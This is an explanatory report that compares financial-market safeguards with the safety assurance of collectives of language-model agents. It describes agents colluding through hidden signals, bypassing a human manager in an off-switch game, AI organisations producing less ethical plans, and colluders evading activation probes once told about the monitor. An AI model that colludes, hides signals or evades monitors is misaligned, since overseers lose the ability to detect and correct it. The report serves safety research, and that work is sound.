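A trading halt stops everyone from trading for a fixed time. After the flash crash, US exchanges tried a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR reports. From 2013, the US introduced price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and lead to a halt if the price stays at the edge of the band. These bands would block a one-cent trade in a $40 share.

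The best-known evidence for halts is the five-second pause in 2010, after which the E-mini stopped falling. This is only one case, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. Halting trade in one place can also drive buyers away elsewhere, because market makers struggle to price a fund when they cannot trade the shares it holds. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, there were nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. Market makers' private pauses had a similar effect in 2010. Safeguards are part of the configuration, so a test of the collective should include them.

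Trading halts triggered by price moves would probably have missed much of Knight's trading. The SEC identifies only 37 of the 154 stocks as having moved more than 10% while Knight dominated trading. A kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once, would have suited the problem better. European Commission rules require firms to have this ability and to be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

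Speed is another reason to block bad orders before they leave the firm. Under RTS 7, a venue's real-time alerts should arrive within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in that time.

In the European flash crash of 2 May 2022, such blocks stopped only part of a mistaken order. According to the FCA's 2024 penalty notice to Citigroup, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that divided it into smaller sales, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the Nordic markets were among the hardest hit.

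As in 2010, the algorithm worked as intended but was given a bad instruction. The controls prevented a much larger loss, but the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. ESMA's briefing calls this kind of warning a soft block and tells firms to also have hard blocks, which traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order.

### Where the comparison with language model agents holds

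Some lessons from trading apply directly to AI agents. Anyone who deploys agents can check that every copy runs the intended version, treat repeated error messages as alerts, and limit spending with a control that the agent cannot override. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand its significance, much as Knight's staff overlooked 97 emails.

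The operator of an agent marketplace could also provide practice products similar to a trading venue's test symbols. It could go further than RTS 7 by requiring every seller to use them at the same time.

The comparison with trading algorithms is weaker for controls. An order has a price and a quantity, so a simple program can reject one that is too large. A message between language model agents has no such numbers, and software cannot easily tell a harmless question from an offer to fix prices. Trading algorithms also submit their orders to venues that can stop all trading in a product. OpenAI's agents used services that nobody had set up as a meeting place, including a public wiki, so there was no single place to halt them.

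AI agents' mistakes may also be harder to reverse than those of trading algorithms. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can recall private data once an agent has leaked it.

A firm also can't count on its algorithms staying simple. The rule behind the 2010 sale fits into one sentence, but nobody can work out from a language model's weights how it will respond to every possible message. Trading firms are beginning to face this problem as they adopt machine learning. The ESMA briefing notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, although firms must still understand how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

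Market safeguards respond to sudden changes. A price band would have blocked the one-cent trades of 2010, but it would not stop AI sellers from gradually raising their prices and keeping them high.

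## Can inspecting each model replace testing the collective?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early case for optimism based on white-box access in their essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Developers can read and change a model's weights, choose what it learns from, and rerun it as often as they like under slightly different conditions. Belrose and Pope also argued that because training adjusts the whole network, it tends to erase a hidden motive that doesn't help with the task, whereas a person can keep a secret desire for years.

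This argument also applies to collectives, because a cartel can't form if every agent reliably refuses to collude or deceive. Vending-Bench Arena provides some support for this, since the cartels there disappeared after Anthropic changed the model's training.

The larger the collective, the more reliably each agent must refuse to join a plot. Suppose each agent would join 1% of the time, independently of the others, and a plot needs at least two members. Five agents would then produce a plot in about 0.1% of runs, while 1,000 agents would produce one in almost every run.

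Critics doubted the optimistic case even for single models. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's weights is very far from understanding what happens inside it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argues that even if controlling an AI is technically easy, competition and poor coordination would still be reasons to worry.

### Failures without a bad agent

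A collective can fail without any of its members misbehaving. The service agents that together exceeded EAIR's compensation cap each stayed within their own limits, and the market makers' systems that paused during the 2010 flash crash worked as designed. Someone inspecting any one of these programs for bad intentions would have found none.

Missing information can have the same effect. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and then gave these tasks to other Claude agents. An agent that doesn't know it is helping with an attack has no harmful intent for a probe to detect.

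### When corrigible agents stop waiting

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible.

They start with one agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, but the person sometimes makes mistakes, so a sufficiently confident agent does better by acting. If the agent's beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when:

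|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

Here β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each expects that, if only one campaign runs, its own would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the profit is the average of these two results, weighted by budget. The table shows the profit that the agent with the smaller budget expects.

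| This agent's choice | Other agent launches | Other agent waits | Other agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the other campaign has been ruled out, the first agent waits for the manager. Otherwise it launches, because a manager free to choose might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The second agent would wait if the first did, but the first launches, so the second does too. Both bypass the manager and expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

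The same formulas show that agents can also get stuck when they are less confident than in the example, where 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Both launching is an equilibrium, meaning neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, whenever each rates its own campaign more than 0.6 above the other's. Beliefs of 0.31 and −0.31 are enough. Both waiting may then be an equilibrium too, and the model does not predict which one the agents would reach.

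The result also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't revise their own. It assumes that one person oversees them both and that everyone gets the same payoff. If the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs, any number of individually corrigible agents are corrigible as a group.

Agrawal and colleagues call this exception a knife-edge, because adding even a small constant to the joint payoff can break it. But a small constant affects only agents near the limit. Adding 0.15 would make an agent with a mean of 0.4 launch when the other agent does, while one with a mean of 0.3 would still wait.

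An inspector who checked each agent alone would have approved both. If the inspector could also read both agents' beliefs and knew how the payoffs combined, they could have calculated the failure in advance, much as surrogate models use single-agent measurements to predict a population. So the theorem rules out inferring the collective's safety from separate safety verdicts on each agent, but it does not rule out using information from inside the agents to predict what they will do together.

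A different design might avoid the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes agents that rank obedience strictly above the reward for doing the task, so no expected profit could justify bypassing the manager. It proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation that also covers agents that create further agents. That guarantee applies only to agents with this design, and a marketplace may contain many agents without it.

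### The same model alone and in an organisation

The corrigibility result is purely mathematical and involves no language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared real models working alone and in groups. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy had to solve a business problem taken from a US enforcement case. One such problem was how to raise a regional bank's profits, based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had raised its own through discriminatory lending. In two more tasks, an AI software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

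With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than a single agent on business goals and worse on ethics. A grader based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude scored ethics on the consultancy tasks. For the software tasks, the ethics score was based on the share of misinformation recommended or sepsis cases missed. The table shows how far the organisation's ethics score fell below the single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1.

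| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores, but they accounted for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations for Opus 4.1 across the tasks. Human raters who judged 74 of the consultancy proposals also found the organisations' work less ethical.

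The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents working on a financial projection or a web search didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that did object often had no effect, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

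Opus 4.5, a newer model, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings without any change to the organisation, but the gap in news recommendations didn't shrink. These results partly support the optimists. However, tests of the single agent would not have predicted this improvement. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics score rose by only about 0.07 from one model to the next, which could be chance, while the organisation's rose by about 0.50.

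Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between acting alone and acting in a group for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for group work. The comparison also used only behavioural tests, so it doesn't show what inspecting the models' activations might have revealed.

### Looking for collusion in activations

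Other researchers have tried to detect collusion from the models' internal activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) placed four agents on a committee and secretly told some of them to push for a particular decision. They trained a probe to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones, then combined the probe's scores for each agent into one score for the group.

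The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 1.00 on new committee scenarios and 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one agent hid the card count in ordinary table talk and another used it to place bets. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games when given the transcripts and some examples from the probes' training data.

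Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, pointed out that every colluder in such tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so the probe might detect the instruction rather than the collusion. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46).

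Training a new probe with the refusers as honest examples raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the new probe had still mostly been detecting the instruction.

The researchers then gave agents identical prompts, let each decide whether to join, and trained another probe on those decisions. This probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instructions, so the activations contain some information about the choice itself.

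AUROC is a poor measure of whether a detector is usable, since an operator can't investigate constant false alarms. The table shows how much collusion each method caught when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs.

| Method and test | Collusion caught |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, hidden signals in blackjack | 100% |
| Rose and colleagues, new kinds of task | 38% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe that mostly reads the instruction | 86% |
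| Mohsin and Rahman, best version of the decision probe | 45% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, reader of agents' public positions | 5% |

The first two figures are less certain than they look because they rest on few honest runs. The first used only 20 honest blackjack games, and finding no false alarms in 20 games is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Mohsin and Rahman make the same objection to the second figure, which rests on at most 36 honest runs, compared with 1,900 for their own committee figures.

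The detection methods transferred much less well to collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to approve each other's work, but a bug prevented the agents from sending each other enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by the researchers' definition. Three of the five detection methods were no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers aren't sure whether the agents colluded on purpose or just judged badly.

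### Comparing the evidence claim by claim

Which kind of evidence is stronger depends on the claim it has to support.

| Claim | Stronger evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A collective failure can happen | Collective test | One recorded case is enough, whereas a probe can only show that an agent is inclined to take part |
| What caused it | Inspection for causes inside a model, collective tests for causes between agents | Each method can change the part it studies and see whether the failure goes away |
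| How often it happens | Collective test | It counts failures directly, whereas a count of alarms includes mistakes |
| What will happen in untested settings | Neither is strong yet | Test results may not carry over, and neither do probes' error rates |
| An agent has a hidden intention | Inspection | An agent can hide its intention from anyone who sees only its behaviour |
| Another developer's closed model is safe to deal with | Collective test | A tester can often run the model but can't read its activations |

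To find causes, Mohsin and Rahman edited the colluders' activations, which no behavioural test can do. When they erased the pattern that their probe reads while the colluders were writing, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern didn't lower it. This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern when it colludes. But the same method could not have explained why the compensation cap in EAIR was broken, because the cause was that no agent could see the total.

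Even a small share of false alarms can distort an estimate of how often collusion occurs. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves collusion, and an operator uses the decision probe on 100,000 runs. The probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 4% of alarms would be real. The operator could correct the estimate, but only with error rates measured by running collectives whose members are known to be honest or colluding.

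In principle, inspection should predict behavior in untested settings better than testing does, because a model's disposition might stay the same when its environment changes. Mohsin and Rahman found some support for this when they moved their instruction-reading probe from committee votes to code review. It still ranked colluding groups above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994), but the alarm threshold that gave 1% false alarms on committees gave 2.5% on code review. The failures to detect uninstructed collusion are more worrying, because developers are least likely to have examples of that kind.

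Something in the setting may also create a disposition that the agents did not have before. Anderson warns that a shared codebase or popular website could make many agents misbehave at once, even if none of them has a harmful goal in other contexts. Inspecting the agents before they encountered that codebase or website could find nothing wrong.

Inspecting each model is most useful when agents hide their intent. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so a monitor reading the discussion had almost no evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights and then gave it ordinary instructions. Their instruction-reading probe separated these agents from copies trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold set on earlier data, it flagged every group containing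 the altered agents and 21% of groups with the honest copies. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups containing altered agents.

Colluders may also learn to avoid detection. Telling agents about the monitor reduced the share of collusion caught from 87% to 71%, and telling colluders to evade it reduced the share to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to fool the probe.

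Closed models are a firmer barrier to inspection. A seller in a marketplace can inspect its own agent if it has the weights, but it normally can't inspect its rivals' agents and has to use stand-ins for them in a testbed.

Inspecting each model can't replace testing the collective, even with much more accurate probes, because some failures occur without any agent having a bad intention for a probe to detect. Testing can't replace inspection either, since colluding agents that hide their intentions can look honest in every recorded run. Inspection comes closest to replacing tests when a failure always requires deliberate deception and the developer has a reliable detector for it and access to every agent's activations. The developer could then skip many runs aimed at that failure, but would first need enough collective tests to show that the detector works.

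## How can both kinds of evidence support one safety argument?

Neither inspection nor collective testing can establish safety alone, so a developer needs a way to combine them. Safety engineers combine evidence in an assurance argument, also called a safety case. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

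### From nuclear plants to AI companies

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed, including carmaking and healthcare. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram that runs from the main claim down to individual test results.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future AI systems that pass certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. The UK's AISI has a research programme that sketches safety cases for models more advanced than today's.

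Buhl and colleagues' own sketch, which came out of AISI, concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person picks the winner. The argument needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at debating.
- An agent that is good at debating is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
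- A few dishonest answers cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim depends on the setting, an offline data centre that staff reset after each batch of work. If any of the four claims is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One missing piece is proof that the agent did not hold back during training, which they expect to require new white-box techniques.

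Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI rely too much on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made over years, and testing is only one step. Safety engineers also try to remove a hazard before they try to make it less likely.

### A market with 500 purchasing agents

AI agents already do some purchasing. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

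Suppose a company runs up to 500 purchasing agents, each buying vegetables for one restaurant. Every day, each agent orders from one of two equally good suppliers. It can see how many orders each supplier has so far and can switch suppliers until the evening deadline. Each supplier can deliver 400 orders a day, so the company wants to prevent either from getting more than that.

The company could remove most of the danger by hiding the order counts. Suppose it keeps them visible because restaurants that share a supplier can share a delivery van.

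The outcome then depends on the majority force β, De Marzo and colleagues' measure of how strongly an agent follows its peers. Their formula gives these results for 500 agents:

| Majority force | Orders at the more popular supplier |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Near 250, with typical swings of about 25 |
| 1.1 | About 376 |
| 1.2 | About 415 |
| 1.5 | About 465 |

The company could therefore try to show that every agent's majority force is at most 0.8. This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract that sets out what its surroundings must provide (the assumption) and what the component will then do (the guarantee). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent. If another service supplies valid authorisation, the agent must keep each refund within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong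 limit, an overpayment does not break the agent's contract.

The contract for a purchasing agent could be:

- **Assumption:** there are at most 500 agents, the order counts are correct, every agent has the company's standard instructions, and agents exchange no messages.
- **Guarantee:** the agent's majority force is at most 0.8.

Inspection and single-agent tests can show whether agents keep the contract, and simulation can show whether a market of agents that keep it avoids overloading a supplier. The formula alone predicts almost no overloads at 0.8, but it omits much that affects real agents' behavior, such as their memory of a late delivery.

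The simulated agents should follow their peers about as strongly as the contract allows. If their peer-following strength is only 0.3, a thousand simulated days without a failure would be weak evidence about agents with a strength of 0.8.

### Writing out the argument

The company's main claim could be that, for the next three months, with at most 500 agents on the current model, the chance that a supplier gets more than 400 orders on a given day is at most 3%. The table shows what each piece of evidence supports.

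| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. Every agent keeps the contract | Single-agent tests with many different order counts, and inspection of how those counts affect the model's activations |
| B. If every agent keeps the contract, overloads occur on at most 0.3% of days | 1,000 simulated days without an overload |
| C. The live market stays within the tested range | Alarms for the number of agents, the model version and any messages |
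| D. After an alarm, staff can assign the orders themselves before the deadline | Rehearsals |

The single-agent evidence for Claim A relies on the assumption that an agent acts the same way in the market as it does alone. The evidence from inspection relies on the assumption that researchers have found every part of the model through which peers influence it. Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that either kind of evidence would prove Claim A if its assumption were right. Claim A can then be false only if both assumptions are wrong. The chance of that is 1% if the assumptions are independent and 10% if they always fail together, and the company settles on 2%.

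This calculation follows Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They cite the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power plant, whose safety case also used two lines of argument for its protection software.

The 2% has to cover all 500 agents together. This is plausible only because they share a model and standard instructions, so one doubt applies to all of them. If each agent needed its own 2%, the doubts would add up to far more than 100%.

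The evidence for claim B is 1,000 clean runs, and the 3/n rule turns these into a bound of 0.003. The company can now combine the two figures. To be cautious, it assumes that a broken contract always causes an overload:

chance of an overload ≤ 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.003 ≈ 0.023

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive the same rule for safety claims in general. More simulation barely changes the total:

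| Clean simulated days | Chance that the contract fails | Total bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0229 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0203 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0130 |

Halving the doubt about the contract helps far more than running 100 times as many simulations. The company should therefore spend any additional money on inspection or single-agent tests.

Overloads should happen on far fewer than 2.3% of days if the contract holds, but could happen every day if it doesn't, so the 2.3% total is not an estimate of how often they will happen.

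The 0.003 bound also holds with only 95% confidence, and a strict assessor would add the other 5% to the total, taking it above 7%. The company can avoid most of that addition without more runs by using 99.9% confidence instead. The same 1,000 clean days then give a bound of 0.007 and a total of about 2.8%, which leaves roughly 0.2 percentage points of the claimed 3% for doubts about claims C and D.

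Claim B also assumes that simulated days resemble real ones, and Bloomfield and Littlewood show how much a small doubt about such an assumption matters. After 4,603 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the engineer is only 99% sure that the tests resemble real use, the doubt about that failure rate doubles from 1% to about 2%, and more tests can't bring it below 1%.

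All these figures are invented, and 2% is probably optimistic for today's methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that the calculated confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse could easily be very low, even zero. The method also doesn't suit very strong claims. To claim less than one failure in 100,000 uses, an expert would need to be more than 99.999% sure of the underlying judgement, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe such an expert.

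### Checking the contract during use

The company can keep testing claim A after launch. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against its contract while the agent works. The monitor distinguishes a rule that the agent has irreversibly broken from one that it may still satisfy, such as a rule requiring a reply that has not arrived yet.

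Majority force is harder to monitor because it can't be detected from a single order. When one supplier leads by 300 orders to 200, an agent with a majority force of 0.8 picks the leader 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% for an agent at 1.0. To catch 90% of breaches of this size with a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor would need about 5,500 choices, or about 800 if the lead were 400 to 100. If 500 agents each reconsider ten times a day, they make 5,000 choices daily, so the monitor could detect a breach within a day or two. It would need somewhat longer if agents' choices depend on one another in ways the formula leaves out.

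The platform could also refuse a supplier's 401st order. This cap would give the company what Strigini (2025) calls a backup claim, a weaker claim that should hold even if the main one is wrong. Suppose the cap stops nine in ten of the overloads that a broken contract would cause. The total bound is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.003, or about 0.005. Simulation alone could not have brought the bound this low, however much the company ran.

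The cap could be even more valuable if it is simple enough to be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* analyses systems with a backup that may be fault-free. The chance that both parts fail is at most the main system's failure rate times the chance that the backup has a fault. With a 1% chance of a fault in the cap, the bound would be 0.023 × 0.01, or 0.00023. However, doubts about the two parts may be connected. For example, agents that learned to email suppliers directly would both break the contract's assumption and bypass the cap.

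For this failure, the few lines of code that enforce the cap may be stronger evidence of safety than the rest of the argument, but most collective failures are harder to block. The cap is part of the configuration, as a trading halt would be, so the simulations should include it.

### Weak points and possible replies

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge an assurance argument by its logic, how well it stands up to criticism, and the risks that remain, as well as by calculation. Critics could raise many objections to a safety argument for the purchasing market.

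The contract may not hold outside the context where the company measured it. An agent that ignores a list of anonymous orders in a single-agent test might follow its peers after a week of late deliveries. Majority force can also change with group size. The company can respond by repeating the measurements in the simulated market and then during a staged release.

A staged release is unusually safe here, because 400 agents or fewer cannot place more than 400 orders and so cannot cause an overload. The company could run 100 agents, then 200, then 400, and measure majority force at each stage. If this cut the doubt about the contract to 0.005, the total bound would fall to about 0.008. A company that never needs more than 400 agents could limit its safety claim to that number and drop the rest of the argument.

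A more difficult objection is that both kinds of evidence may be wrong for the same reason. Agents that recognise a test might follow their peers less, both when tested alone and in simulation, which would make the 0.02 and the 0.003 too low. Adding the two figures allows for failures that happen together, but it can't correct figures that are too low. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that learning that one assumption is false should also lower confidence in the other, because it suggests that the engineers don't understand the system well.

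Using a different AI model to check each kind of evidence would help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Data from real use and simple counts of orders are better checks because they do not depend on a language model's judgement. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests basing one layer of protection on a model of the physical system that shares nothing with the language model.

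The argument may also omit an important condition, such as a difference in prices. Suppose prices were equal on every simulated day, and then one supplier offers a discount. Each agent now picks that supplier 62% of the time when its peers are evenly split. If agents ignored one another, the supplier would get about 309 orders. With a majority force of 0.8, it gets about 408 and is overloaded, even though every agent has kept its contract.

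The company could add a maximum price difference to the permitted range of operation and stop automatic ordering outside that range. It should also set an alarm for overloads, triggered for example by 350 orders at one supplier, which would work even if nobody had thought of discounts. This alarm would not detect other kinds of failure, such as agents accepting secret payments from a supplier. The main claim should therefore be that overloads are unlikely, not that the market is safe.

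Finally, some restaurants may want to bring their own agents, which the company can't inspect. Instead of relying on a contract, the company can assume the worst case, in which all these outsiders choose the same supplier. If 50 of the 500 agents are outsiders, the formula predicts that this supplier will get about 334 orders and be overloaded on fewer than one day in 10,000. With 100 outsiders, the supplier would get about 377 orders and be overloaded on roughly 4% of days. The company could therefore admit 50 outsiders, limit each to one order, and repeat the simulations with them included.

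This works only if outsiders have no way to influence the company's agents except through their orders. Bensalem and colleagues warn that agents can mislead one another with messages that contain no obviously harmful instruction. They propose a separate layer that would trace each instruction to a verified person. Without that layer, the company would have to keep outside agents' messages out of the market.

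### Has anyone published such an argument?

Nobody seems to have published a safety case for a collective of language model agents. The debate sketch covers single agents, as does the architecture from Bensalem and colleagues, who call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for using proofs about the parts of a multi-agent system to prove that the whole system is safe. It lists contracts between language model agents as an open problem.

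*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes layered safety controls for a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such controls could be evidence in an assurance argument, but someone would still have to state the claim and show that the controls are enough.

The closest precedent is in robotics. *AERoS* (2023) sets out a process for assuring the emergent behaviour of robot swarms, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, and applies it to robots that run a public cloakroom. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of swarm with mathematical models, simple and detailed simulations, and real robots, checking each against the others. Swarm robots usually follow short programmed rules, so engineers can read much of each robot's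 contract directly from its code. For language model agents, the company would have to establish the contract by experiment and repeat the measurements whenever the model changes.
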